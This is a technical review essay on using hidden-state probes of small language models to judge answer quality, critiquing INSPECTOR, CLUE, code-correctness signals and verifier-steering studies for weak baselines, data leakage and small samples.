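The hypothesis is that hidden states contain more information about an answer's quality than the written verdict does, and that judging takes less capacity than solving. INSPECTOR tests only the first claim, because it compares two ways of getting a judgment from a small model and doesn't measure how many of the questions that model can solve.

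*Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compared judging with solving more directly. Two models answered questions about a passage and then judged their own answers. On three of four benchmarks, they were better at answering than at judging. However, the models gave their verdicts in writing, and a probe of their hidden states might have judged better.

### From a prompt to a score

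The researchers built the training data in three steps:

1. Llama-3-8B answered about 7,500 GSM8K questions, 7,500 MATH questions and 994 GPQA questions. They chose a middling model so that the answers would vary in quality.
2. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects: semantic consistency (whether the solution sticks to the facts of the problem), logicality, informativeness (whether it includes enough working to check), fluency and factuality. It had no reference answer, and the required format put the score before the justification.
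3. For each aspect, they found the rarest score and kept only that many answers at every score. If the rarest score had 34 answers, the set had 5 × 34 = 170. They trained the probe on 80% of the set and tested it on the rest.

A small model then reads nearly the same prompt, without the worked example. At each layer it computes one vector for every token. Answers differ in length, so the researchers pool these vectors into one of fixed size, most successfully by taking the mean:

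$$\mathbf{r}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_t$ is the vector for token t at layer ℓ, and S is the number of tokens in the prompt. For example, the mean of three token vectors (2, 0), (4, 6) and (0, 3) is (2, 3). The researchers also tried using only the last token's vector, or the lowest or highest value of each coordinate across the tokens.

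Each Qwen3-1.7B vector contains 2,048 numbers, enough for a classifier trained on only a few hundred examples to easily fit chance patterns. Principal component analysis reduces each vector to 50 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between answers as possible. The researchers add a few summary statistics, including some that describe how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt.

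The simplest probe is logistic regression. For a vector of features **x**, it calculates

$$P(\text{high score}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights **w** and the constant b, leaving the small model unchanged. A similar probe predicts which of the five scores DeepSeek-V3 gave. The researchers tested every layer, started with the best one and added others from the top five only if they improved the prediction. They also tried random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks, but logistic regression did best.

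### Results by benchmark and aspect

Li and colleagues report F1 scores. For a class such as "high", precision is the share of the answers labelled high that really are high, and recall is the share of the high answers that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The paper reports F1 averaged across classes, weighted by the number of answers in each class. In the two-class task, scores of 4 and 5 count as high, so about 60% of the balanced set is low. A classifier that always predicts "low" has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Its F1 for the high class is zero, so its weighted average is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. With five classes, random guessing gets about 20%.

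The table gives each model's average over the 15 combinations of benchmark and aspect.

| Small model | Five classes, prompted | Five classes, probe | Two classes, prompted | Two classes, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18% | 52% | 52% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 49% | 46% | 78% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 53% | 52% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 51% | 58% | 78% |

Li and colleagues describe the results as 50–60% for five classes and 80–90% for two, which slightly overstates the averages. The probes still did far better than the prompted models, which were close to guessing on the five-class task. Model size made almost no difference to the probes' results. That fits the idea that judging needs little capacity, but the same pattern would appear if the probes relied on simple features of the text that any model represents.

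The next table shows the probe on Qwen3-1.7B, with more detail for GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

| Aspect | GSM8K, two classes | MATH, two classes | GPQA, two classes | GPQA, five classes | GPQA test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | 76.1% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 40.9% | 22 |
| Logicality | 72.8% | 83.7% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 31 |
| Informativeness | 72.1% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 59.8% | 142 |
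| Fluency | 88.3% | 92.7% | 96.1% | 45.0% | 26 |
| Factuality | 81.3% | 73.4% | 87.1% | 54.4% | 46 |

Fluency was the easiest aspect to sort into high and low. Its two-class score, averaged over all four models and three benchmarks, was 89%, compared with 75% for logicality. With five classes, logicality scored slightly higher, at 56% to 52%, but the fluency tests had at most 27 answers. A high fluency score is of little use for judging hard reasoning, because the mistakes that matter often appear in well-written solutions.

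The 87.1% for factuality on GPQA is the most surprising result, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters is unlikely to know much graduate-level science. It corresponds to about 40 correct predictions out of 46, which is consistent with a true rate from about 74% to 94%.

The GPQA data also include 448 questions twice. Li and colleagues combined GPQA's main set of 448 questions with its extended set of 546, which already includes the main set, and their total of 994 shows that they did not remove the duplicates. Llama-3-8B answered at temperature zero, which normally produces the same answer to the same prompt, so copies of one answer could be in both the training and test parts. The balanced factuality set includes all but one of the answers that DeepSeek-V3 scored 4 or 5, so roughly 70% of those answers in the test part could have a copy in the training part. A probe could do well by recognising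 the copies.

### Weak baselines

The comparison with prompting may exaggerate what hidden states add, because the prompted models sampled their scores at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple method that avoids this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 3 and 4 a probability of one half each, the result is always 3.5. On single answers, these weighted scores correlated with the reference ratings at least as well as the other methods did, and they required no training. The models in that study were mostly much larger, but INSPECTOR should still have been compared with this method.

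Li and colleagues also trained an older language model, RoBERTa, to predict the scores directly from the text. Its two-class results on all 15 test sets exactly match those of a classifier that always predicts "low". The same is true of a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on five of the sets. These baselines evidently learned nothing useful in those cases, so beating them doesn't show that the probe uses more than surface features such as length.

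### Filtering training data

The researchers also tested whether the probes could select good training examples. The probes on Qwen3-1.7B marked each of Llama-3-8B's answers as high or low on the five aspects, and an answer's score was the number of highs, from 0 to 5. The researchers ranked the answers by this score and fine-tuned an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on. They compared the results with those from answers ranked by DeepSeek-V3's scores and answers chosen at random.

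The student model did about as well with the probe's selection as with DeepSeek-V3's. Both usually beat random selection, although random selection sometimes matched them in the middle of the range. Performance rose at first, fell as worse answers entered the training set, and recovered when the set was large enough.

This is a more practical test than agreement with DeepSeek-V3, because the student has to solve problems with known answers. But the researchers left out the most obvious filter, keeping only the answers whose final result matches the key. The GSM8K ranking probably also had many ties, since DeepSeek-V3 gave about 85% or more of the answers a 4 or 5 on every aspect. The GPQA test used the 198 "diamond" questions, which all belong to the main set, so the student could have trained on answers to its own test questions.

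### Imitating a judge and being right

Every label in the main experiment is a score from DeepSeek-V3, so any disagreement with DeepSeek-V3 counts as an error by the probe, even if the answer key would support the probe. The test therefore can't show how accurate the probe is, or that it is more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.

The probe's rate of agreement with DeepSeek-V3 does not determine its accuracy. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 gives the right verdict on 85 of 100 answers, and the probe agrees with it on 80. If the 20 disagreements include all 15 of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes, the probe is right 95 times. If all 20 are on answers that DeepSeek-V3 judged correctly, the probe is right only 65 times. If the disagreements are unrelated to DeepSeek-V3's mistakes, the probe is right about 71 times (0.80 × 85 + 0.20 × 15).

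A probe can in principle become better than its teacher, because training on many labels may average out the teacher's random mistakes. But it will learn any consistent bias, such as overrating polished solutions. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of judges on mathematics problems, could predict 70–75% of the verdicts from simple features of style, such as sequences of parts of speech, so a probe could imitate much of such a judge without following the mathematics.

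Copied mistakes are most likely on GPQA, because DeepSeek-V3 may not know whether a claim in graduate-level chemistry is true. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference agreed with experts much less on questions the judges themselves had answered wrongly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single model for the scores may bias the probes, that their definitions of the five aspects may not suit every task, and that they didn't test areas such as code.

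A better experiment would use the answer keys that all three benchmarks have. The researchers could mark each of Llama-3-8B's final answers as right or wrong, then measure how often DeepSeek-V3, the probe and the prompted small model accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The cases where DeepSeek-V3 misjudges the answer would be the most informative. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the answer's length would show how much the hidden states add, and recording whether the small model can solve each question would test the claim that judging takes less capacity than solving. A full test of logicality would also need expert graders, because answer keys can't identify a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

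### Small samples and early layers

The balanced test sets contain between 17 and 142 answers. On the smallest, fluency on GSM8K, one answer changes the result by about six points. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so five kinds of pooling give 140 combinations, not counting the choice of classifier. With so few examples, some will look good by luck. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem in its own probe experiments, where taking the best of 29 layers would give the probe a slight advantage even if there were nothing to find.

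Li and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to test each option. If they did this only within the training data, the search didn't inflate the test scores. But they highlight the best of the four small models on each test, which probably makes those figures somewhat too high.

The best settings also raise doubts about what the probes detect. The researchers conclude that information about quality is strongest in the middle and upper layers. Yet the best two-class result for logicality on GPQA, 80.9%, came from layer 3 of Llama-3.2-1B. A model has done little processing by then, so it probably hasn't followed a long scientific argument. With 31 test answers, layer 3 may have scored best by chance.

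Balancing the scores makes training easier, but the results don't show how the probe would perform on ordinary answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 993 GPQA answers for logicality and gave only 118 of them a 4 or 5. If a probe classified 75% of both the high and low answers correctly, close to the result for Qwen3-1.7B, it would approve about 89 of the high answers and 219 of the 875 low ones, so only 29% of its approvals would match DeepSeek-V3's. The probe's scores are also specific to the dataset it was trained on. Probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse, had two-class results between 24% and 63%.

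### Other evidence on hidden judgments

Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to use probes for evaluation, but several earlier papers explored similar ideas. *RepEval* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used model representations to assess text quality, and *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to choose between two answers. Such work supports the claim that a written verdict can leave out useful information, as does *JudgeBreak*. Its probes on Qwen3-32B picked the better of two texts 78.1% of the time, mostly on subjective tasks such as creative writing, compared with 70.1% for the best of the reward models and simply prompted GPT-5.4 judges.

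In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason for the gap. One model rated the similarity of two matching sentences 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers altered activations inside five models and traced such conflicts to late components that convert a shared internal judgment into the requested format. This suggests that a model can misreport its internal judgment, which may itself be wrong.

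Mukherjee and Sitaram's *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply to INSPECTOR. They trained probes on 50 open models, using labels from eight existing benchmarks instead of another model's scores. The table compares the probes with the models' own verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers.

| Benchmark | Written verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better | 45.6% | 84.6% |
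| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% |

The gain on LLMBar is partly due to length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore contained information beyond these features.

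On JudgeBench, where length gives almost no clue to the right answer, the probes gained nothing. Judges that write out their reasoning have scored far higher on the same pairs. The small models probably hadn't worked out the solutions, so the probes had no solution to read in their hidden states.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested single answers scored against a rubric, the format that INSPECTOR uses. On two sets of answers in Indian languages, neither the written scores nor the probes correlated meaningfully with human scores. Each set had only 80 human scores, and the languages and tasks differ from INSPECTOR's, so the result isn't a failed replication of INSPECTOR. By contrast, *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported that information from the middle and upper layers improved agreement with people on single answers.

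No direct replication of INSPECTOR seems to have appeared. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) cites INSPECTOR's hypothesis as the basis for a probe that detects when an AI agent is stuck, but the probe was trained on only 35 examples with approximate labels.

### What the probe saves

A probe needs only one pass over the prompt, while a judge that writes its verdict has to run the model again for every token of its reply. But most of INSPECTOR's reduction in computation comes from using a smaller model. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so reading an 800-token prompt and writing a 100-token reply takes it about 25 times as much arithmetic as Qwen3-1.7B needs to read the same prompt. Li and colleagues call the probe "orders of magnitude cheaper" but didn't measure the difference. The probe uses almost as much computation as prompting the same small model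 for a single digit.

The probes also need many labels from DeepSeek-V3, which gave more than 37,000 scores to the GSM8K answers. Balancing left only 1,040 examples for the probes, because every aspect had at least one score that DeepSeek-V3 rarely gave. A developer who wanted to grade those answers only once would already have DeepSeek-V3's scores and wouldn't need a probe.

The saving matters when a developer has to judge far more answers than the teacher labelled, for example to filter millions of training examples or check every step an agent takes. The developer may tolerate the probe's mistakes in a rough first filter. For a benchmark of a thousand difficult questions, paying for a stronger judge would usually make more sense.

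## Whether hidden-state judges work on new tasks and harder errors

INSPECTOR builds on the older idea that a language model's hidden states contain information about the truth that its written answers leave out. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Predictors trained on trivia also helped pick out the mathematics and coding questions a model could answer, though their probabilities were unreliable there. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) searched hidden states for truth without any labels. It wrote out each yes-or-no question once with each answer, then looked for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions added up to one. The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared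 with 67.2% for the models' own answers.

A probe can use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, or those of a separate model that reads the finished text, as INSPECTOR does. The writer's hidden states may contain information that the text doesn't, such as signs that the model was guessing. But companies that sell closed models don't usually give customers access to these states. A separate reader can handle text from any source, but it has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for the writer, in that two models of similar ability were each somewhat better at predicting their own successes than the other's.

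### CLUE: comparing a solution with past successes and failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, used the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution. They record these at every layer just before the model starts reasoning and again when it finishes, and subtract the first set from the second:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

The subtraction is meant to remove what comes from the question and leave the effect of the reasoning. Liang's team collected 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions by the same model to older mathematics problems, and averaged the changes for each group. A new solution counts as correct if its change is closer to the average success than to the average failure. With L layers, the distance between a change A and an average B is

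$$d(A, B) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert a_l - b_l \rVert$$

where $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the vectors at layer l. Suppose a model has two layers. If a solution is 1 and 3 units from the average success, and 4 and 2 units from the average failure, the mean distances are 2 and 3, so CLUE accepts it. The method trains no classifier, but it does need labelled solutions.

The table compares CLUE with GPT-4o on solutions to the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American math competition. GPT-4o received only the final write-up, and did worse when it also received the reasoning that came before it.

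| Solutions | Correct accepted, CLUE | Wrong rejected, CLUE | Correct accepted, GPT-4o | Wrong rejected, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 72.9% | 87.4% | 57.2% | 59.7% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 82.9% | 86.4% | 60.8% | 58.3% |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 89.5% | 51.3% | 84.3% | 63.1% |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 80.7% | 70.1% | 85.1% | 34.4% |

CLUE was much better on the weaker model's solutions. On Polaris's 2024 solutions, its overall accuracy was one point higher than GPT-4o's, but only because 79% of those solutions were correct. Its balanced accuracy was 70%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also a weak baseline, since reasoning models have long been better judges of mathematics.

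Each exam paper has only 30 problems, and the models attempted each one 64 times. A method that merely recognised the hard problems would therefore score well in this test, but that wouldn't help it choose among attempts at the same problem. The next table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among all 64 attempts, and among the 16 attempts closest to CLUE's average success.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
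|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7% → 70.0% | 36.7% → 43.3% | 44.4% → 44.4% |
| Polaris-4B | 80.0% → 80.0% | 80.0% → 83.3% | 56.6% → 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 90.0% → 93.3% | 83.3% → 86.7% | 61.1% → 62.6% |

CLUE never lowered accuracy in these comparisons, even on GPQA's science questions, where it used averages from mathematics. But the AIME gains were only zero to four problems. The GPQA percentages are consistent with a set of 198 questions, so the gains there were zero, six and three questions. CLUE probably carries some information from mathematics to science, but not much.

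Liang's team also tested CLUE by running one model's solutions through a different model. When Nemotron-1.5B processed DeepSeek-7B's solutions to the 2024 exam, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, a difference of one problem.

### Code judges on new benchmarks and languages

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested more directly whether such signals carry over to new tasks. They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

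$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one faulty program, in which the correct program scores higher. If three correct programs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two faulty ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct program scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where the user sets the pass mark.

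Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem. They then judged their own programs with a single "Yes" or "No" and no written reasoning. The researchers compared six signals:

- **Confidence** is the probability the model gives to its one-word verdict, or to "Yes".
- **The probe** is a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the verdict.
- **LAT** measures how far that hidden state lies along the direction that best separates passing programs from failing ones.
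- **Counterfactual simulation** copies a small part of the hidden state into 16 other judgments and measures how strongly their verdicts change to match.
- **The value probe** is a logistic regression on that same small part, which training has selected because copying it changes verdicts.
- **EigenScore** measures how similar the hidden states are across several attempts at one problem.

The researchers used the signals to predict either whether a program passed its tests or whether the model's verdict on the program was right. The first table shows AUROC when they trained and tested a signal in the same programming language (Python, C++ or Java), and when they trained it in one of these languages and tested it in another.

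| Signal | Program, Qwen3-Coder | Program, gpt-oss | Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | Verdict, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| LAT | 0.807 → 0.799 | 0.760 → 0.666 | – | – |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 → 0.806 | 0.820 → 0.710 | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.808 → 0.691 |
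| Value probe | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.846 → 0.666 | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

The ordinary probe was among the best signals in a familiar language, but its score fell by 0.09 to 0.17 in a new one. Confidence scored about the same in both, since it needs almost no training. For program correctness on gpt-oss, no trained signal was measurably better than confidence in the new language. The value probe held up best on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, where it scored about 0.04 above the best simpler signal, but it had no such lead on gpt-oss.

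Changing the benchmark hurt judgments about verdicts more. LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The next table shows results for Qwen3-Coder. Both figures in each pair come from the same test set, but the first is for a signal trained on the benchmark being tested and the second is for a signal trained on the other benchmark.

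| Signal | Program, BigCodeBench | Program, LiveCodeBench | Verdict, BigCodeBench | Verdict, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.648 → 0.650 | 0.815 → 0.815 | 0.555 → 0.552 | 0.672 → 0.669 |
| Probe | 0.688 → 0.656 | 0.844 → 0.697 | 0.639 → 0.480 | 0.699 → 0.516 |
| LAT | 0.590 → 0.580 | 0.844 → 0.731 | – | – |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.635 → 0.644 | 0.839 → 0.813 | 0.560 → 0.453 | 0.692 → 0.680 |
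| Value probe | 0.664 → 0.642 | 0.838 → 0.815 | 0.579 → 0.485 | 0.740 → 0.695 |

A probe trained to predict whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right became useless on the other benchmark. The same happened with gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, where the probe's score fell from 0.829 to 0.476. Signals for program correctness transferred better.

EigenScore gives one score per problem, so it was tested on predicting whether at least half of a model's programs would pass. It uses no labels, so it has no training that could fail to carry over to new tasks, but for Qwen3-Coder it scored only 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench.

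Much of the success in predicting program correctness came from recognising which problems the model tends to fail. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten on a hard one. A signal that gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, yet it doesn't separate good programs from bad ones within either problem. Campos and colleagues found that, in a new language, AUROC within a single problem was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every signal. Across problems, a probe given only the problem, before Qwen3-Coder wrote any code, scored 0.891, about the same as the 0.886 of a probe given the program.

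Such a signal could still help a developer decide which problems need proper testing. It would be a poor way to choose among several programs for the same problem, or to judge someone else's program.

### Probes that detect something else

A probe learns any feature that separates its labels, whether or not that feature has to do with correctness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for the method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for the probe with the lowest value of

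$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities for the two versions of a question. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would give them 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, making the sum in the formula zero. But a probe could also get zero by giving 1 and 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 for the rest. In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The methods often sorted the prompts by that word, and their accuracy in judging whether a review was positive fell to chance.

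Labels don't fully solve the problem, because an irrelevant feature can correlate with the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three types of reasoning. Each type had 250 questions and came from a different dataset. The probe was 100% accurate. When they removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

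Each type of reasoning came from only one dataset, so removing the effect of the dataset also removes any effect of the type. The fall to chance therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the type. The experiment does show that the original 100% was no evidence of one. The probe predicted the type of reasoning, not whether an answer was right, but a correctness probe runs a similar risk. Like INSPECTOR, it needs to be compared with a method that sees only the text.

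### Locating the step where reasoning fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with a text-based classifier in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They had two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempt about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each. The probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The classifier, which used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Using the hidden states improved the prediction, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum.

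They then tested whether probes could find the step at which a wrong attempt went beyond recovery. To label it, they stopped an attempt at various points, let the model continue several times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If $V_t$ is the success rate after step t, the best chance still to come is

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The failing step is the first one at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose the success rate is 50% before the model starts, then 0%, 38%, 0% and 0% after its first four steps. The failing step is the third rather than the first, because the model still had a 38% chance of success after the second.

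Failing steps typically come about 70 to 75% of the way through an attempt. The researchers therefore compared the probes with a rule that picks a step at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length. The table shows how often each method picked a step within two steps of the labelled one.

| Test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, probe trained to predict the step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B model, same design, separate set of labels | 42.9% | 44.6% |
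| 8B model, probe trained on success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the rule in any of these tests. Averaging five probes beat it by 2.6 points with one weighting of the training data, but gave no clear gain with the other. Continuing the attempt from different points worked far better, finding the labelled step 80.4% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the search used the same recorded success rates that defined the labels.

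The hidden states may contain more information than these probes recovered. Some labels are noisy because they rest on as few as four continuations from a point, and for about half of the attempts, the hidden state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The failing step is also a different target from the first invalid step, which a proof grader would want to find, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it.

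With a pass mark of 0.5, the probe for final answers also approved 81% of the 8B model's wrong attempts that had become unrecoverable partway through, but only 47% of those the model could still have rescued. A probe trained on success rates from the same hidden states ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so which failures look worst depends on how the probe is trained.

### Changing how strict a judge is

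A probe can show that hidden states contain information about a verdict, but not that the model uses it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, changed the hidden states of a judge and observed the effect on its verdicts. Their judge checks a mathematics solution written by a separate model. It goes through the solution one step at a time, writes a paragraph on each step, and then identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none.

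The researchers suspected that the judge leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph about it. They had the judge check each of a set of faulty solutions 16 times, and kept those where it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. They then recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the paragraph on the wrong step. The average state before a correct rejection, minus the average before a wrong acceptance, gives a direction d that should make the judge stricter:

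$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{rejected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{accepted}}$$

While the judge checks a new solution, the researchers add a multiple α of this direction at each blank line and rescale the result to its original length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h + \alpha d}{\lVert h + \alpha d \rVert}$$

If h is (5, 0) and αd is (1, 8), the sum is (6, 8), which has length 10. Rescaling it to length 5 gives (3, 4).

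With Qwen3-8B on competition problems, this reduced the number of faulty solutions the judge accepted by up to 33.3%. A second direction, made in the same way from correct solutions, reduced the number of correct solutions it rejected by up to 56.5%. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The judge's explanations changed along with its verdicts. In one case, the original judge repeated a solution's claim that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 equals x + 44, while the adjusted judge recalculated it and got x + 59.

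Making the judge stricter on every solution also makes it reject more correct ones, much as the strict prompt did in *SoundnessBench*. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a probe to estimate whether a solution is correct, then makes the judge stricter if the solution looks wrong and more lenient if it looks right. The table shows the results on Hard2Verify, a set of problems from recent international competitions. A wrong solution counts as caught only if the judge identifies the exact step. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

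| Judge and method | Wrong solutions caught | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, improved prompt | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, majority of eight checks | 18.8% | 92.1% | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, its usual prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B, majority of eight checks | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7 |
| FARE-20B, VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

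VerifySteer caught the most errors with both judges, using about a seventh of the computation that eight checks require. With Qwen3-8B, it beat the majority vote on F1, which rewards improvement in the lower of the two rates, but had a lower plain average of the two rates (49% against 55%). FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b with extra training as a judge, improved on both measures but still failed to locate almost two-thirds of the errors.

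The strictness experiments add causal evidence, because moving the hidden state in different directions made the judge harsher or more lenient, which a general disturbance is unlikely to do. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that experiments that change hidden states deserve more weight than probes alone, since a probe may pick up information the model never uses.

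But a direction that controls a verdict needn't contain information about whether the verdict is right. In the code study, copying the selected part of gpt-oss's hidden state at some layers changed its verdicts as intended more than 90% of the time. Yet a probe on that part was no better than a probe on a random part at predicting which verdicts were correct. A developer could use such a direction to make an overly lenient judge stricter, but would still need another way to tell which solutions need a stricter check.

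Developers also cannot assume that steering will work wherever a probe does. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites research in which the effects of steering varied widely across 36 models, and other work in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning.

### Medicine, law and other specialist fields

None of these studies tested a probe against the verdicts of doctors, lawyers or other practitioners. The closest is a test of CLUE on WebInstruct-verified, a set of questions from fields including physics, law, finance and the humanities. Liang's team computed new averages from 5,000 of these questions and tested CLUE on another 1,000. CLUE correctly judged 60.4% of Nemotron-1.5B's answers and 59.2% of Polaris-4B's, compared with 54.0% and 48.1% when GPT-4o was the judge.

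These results are weak even without considering how they would apply to law. The published counts appear to split Nemotron's answers into 1,263 of one kind and 2,737 of the other, so a judge that always gave the more common verdict would have been right 68% of the time, or 56% for Polaris. The paper gives no separate figures for law or finance, and GPT-4o supplied the labels by comparing each answer with a reference. Such labels can work for questions with definite answers, but they wouldn't show whether a probe could recognise premature medical advice or a badly reasoned ruling.
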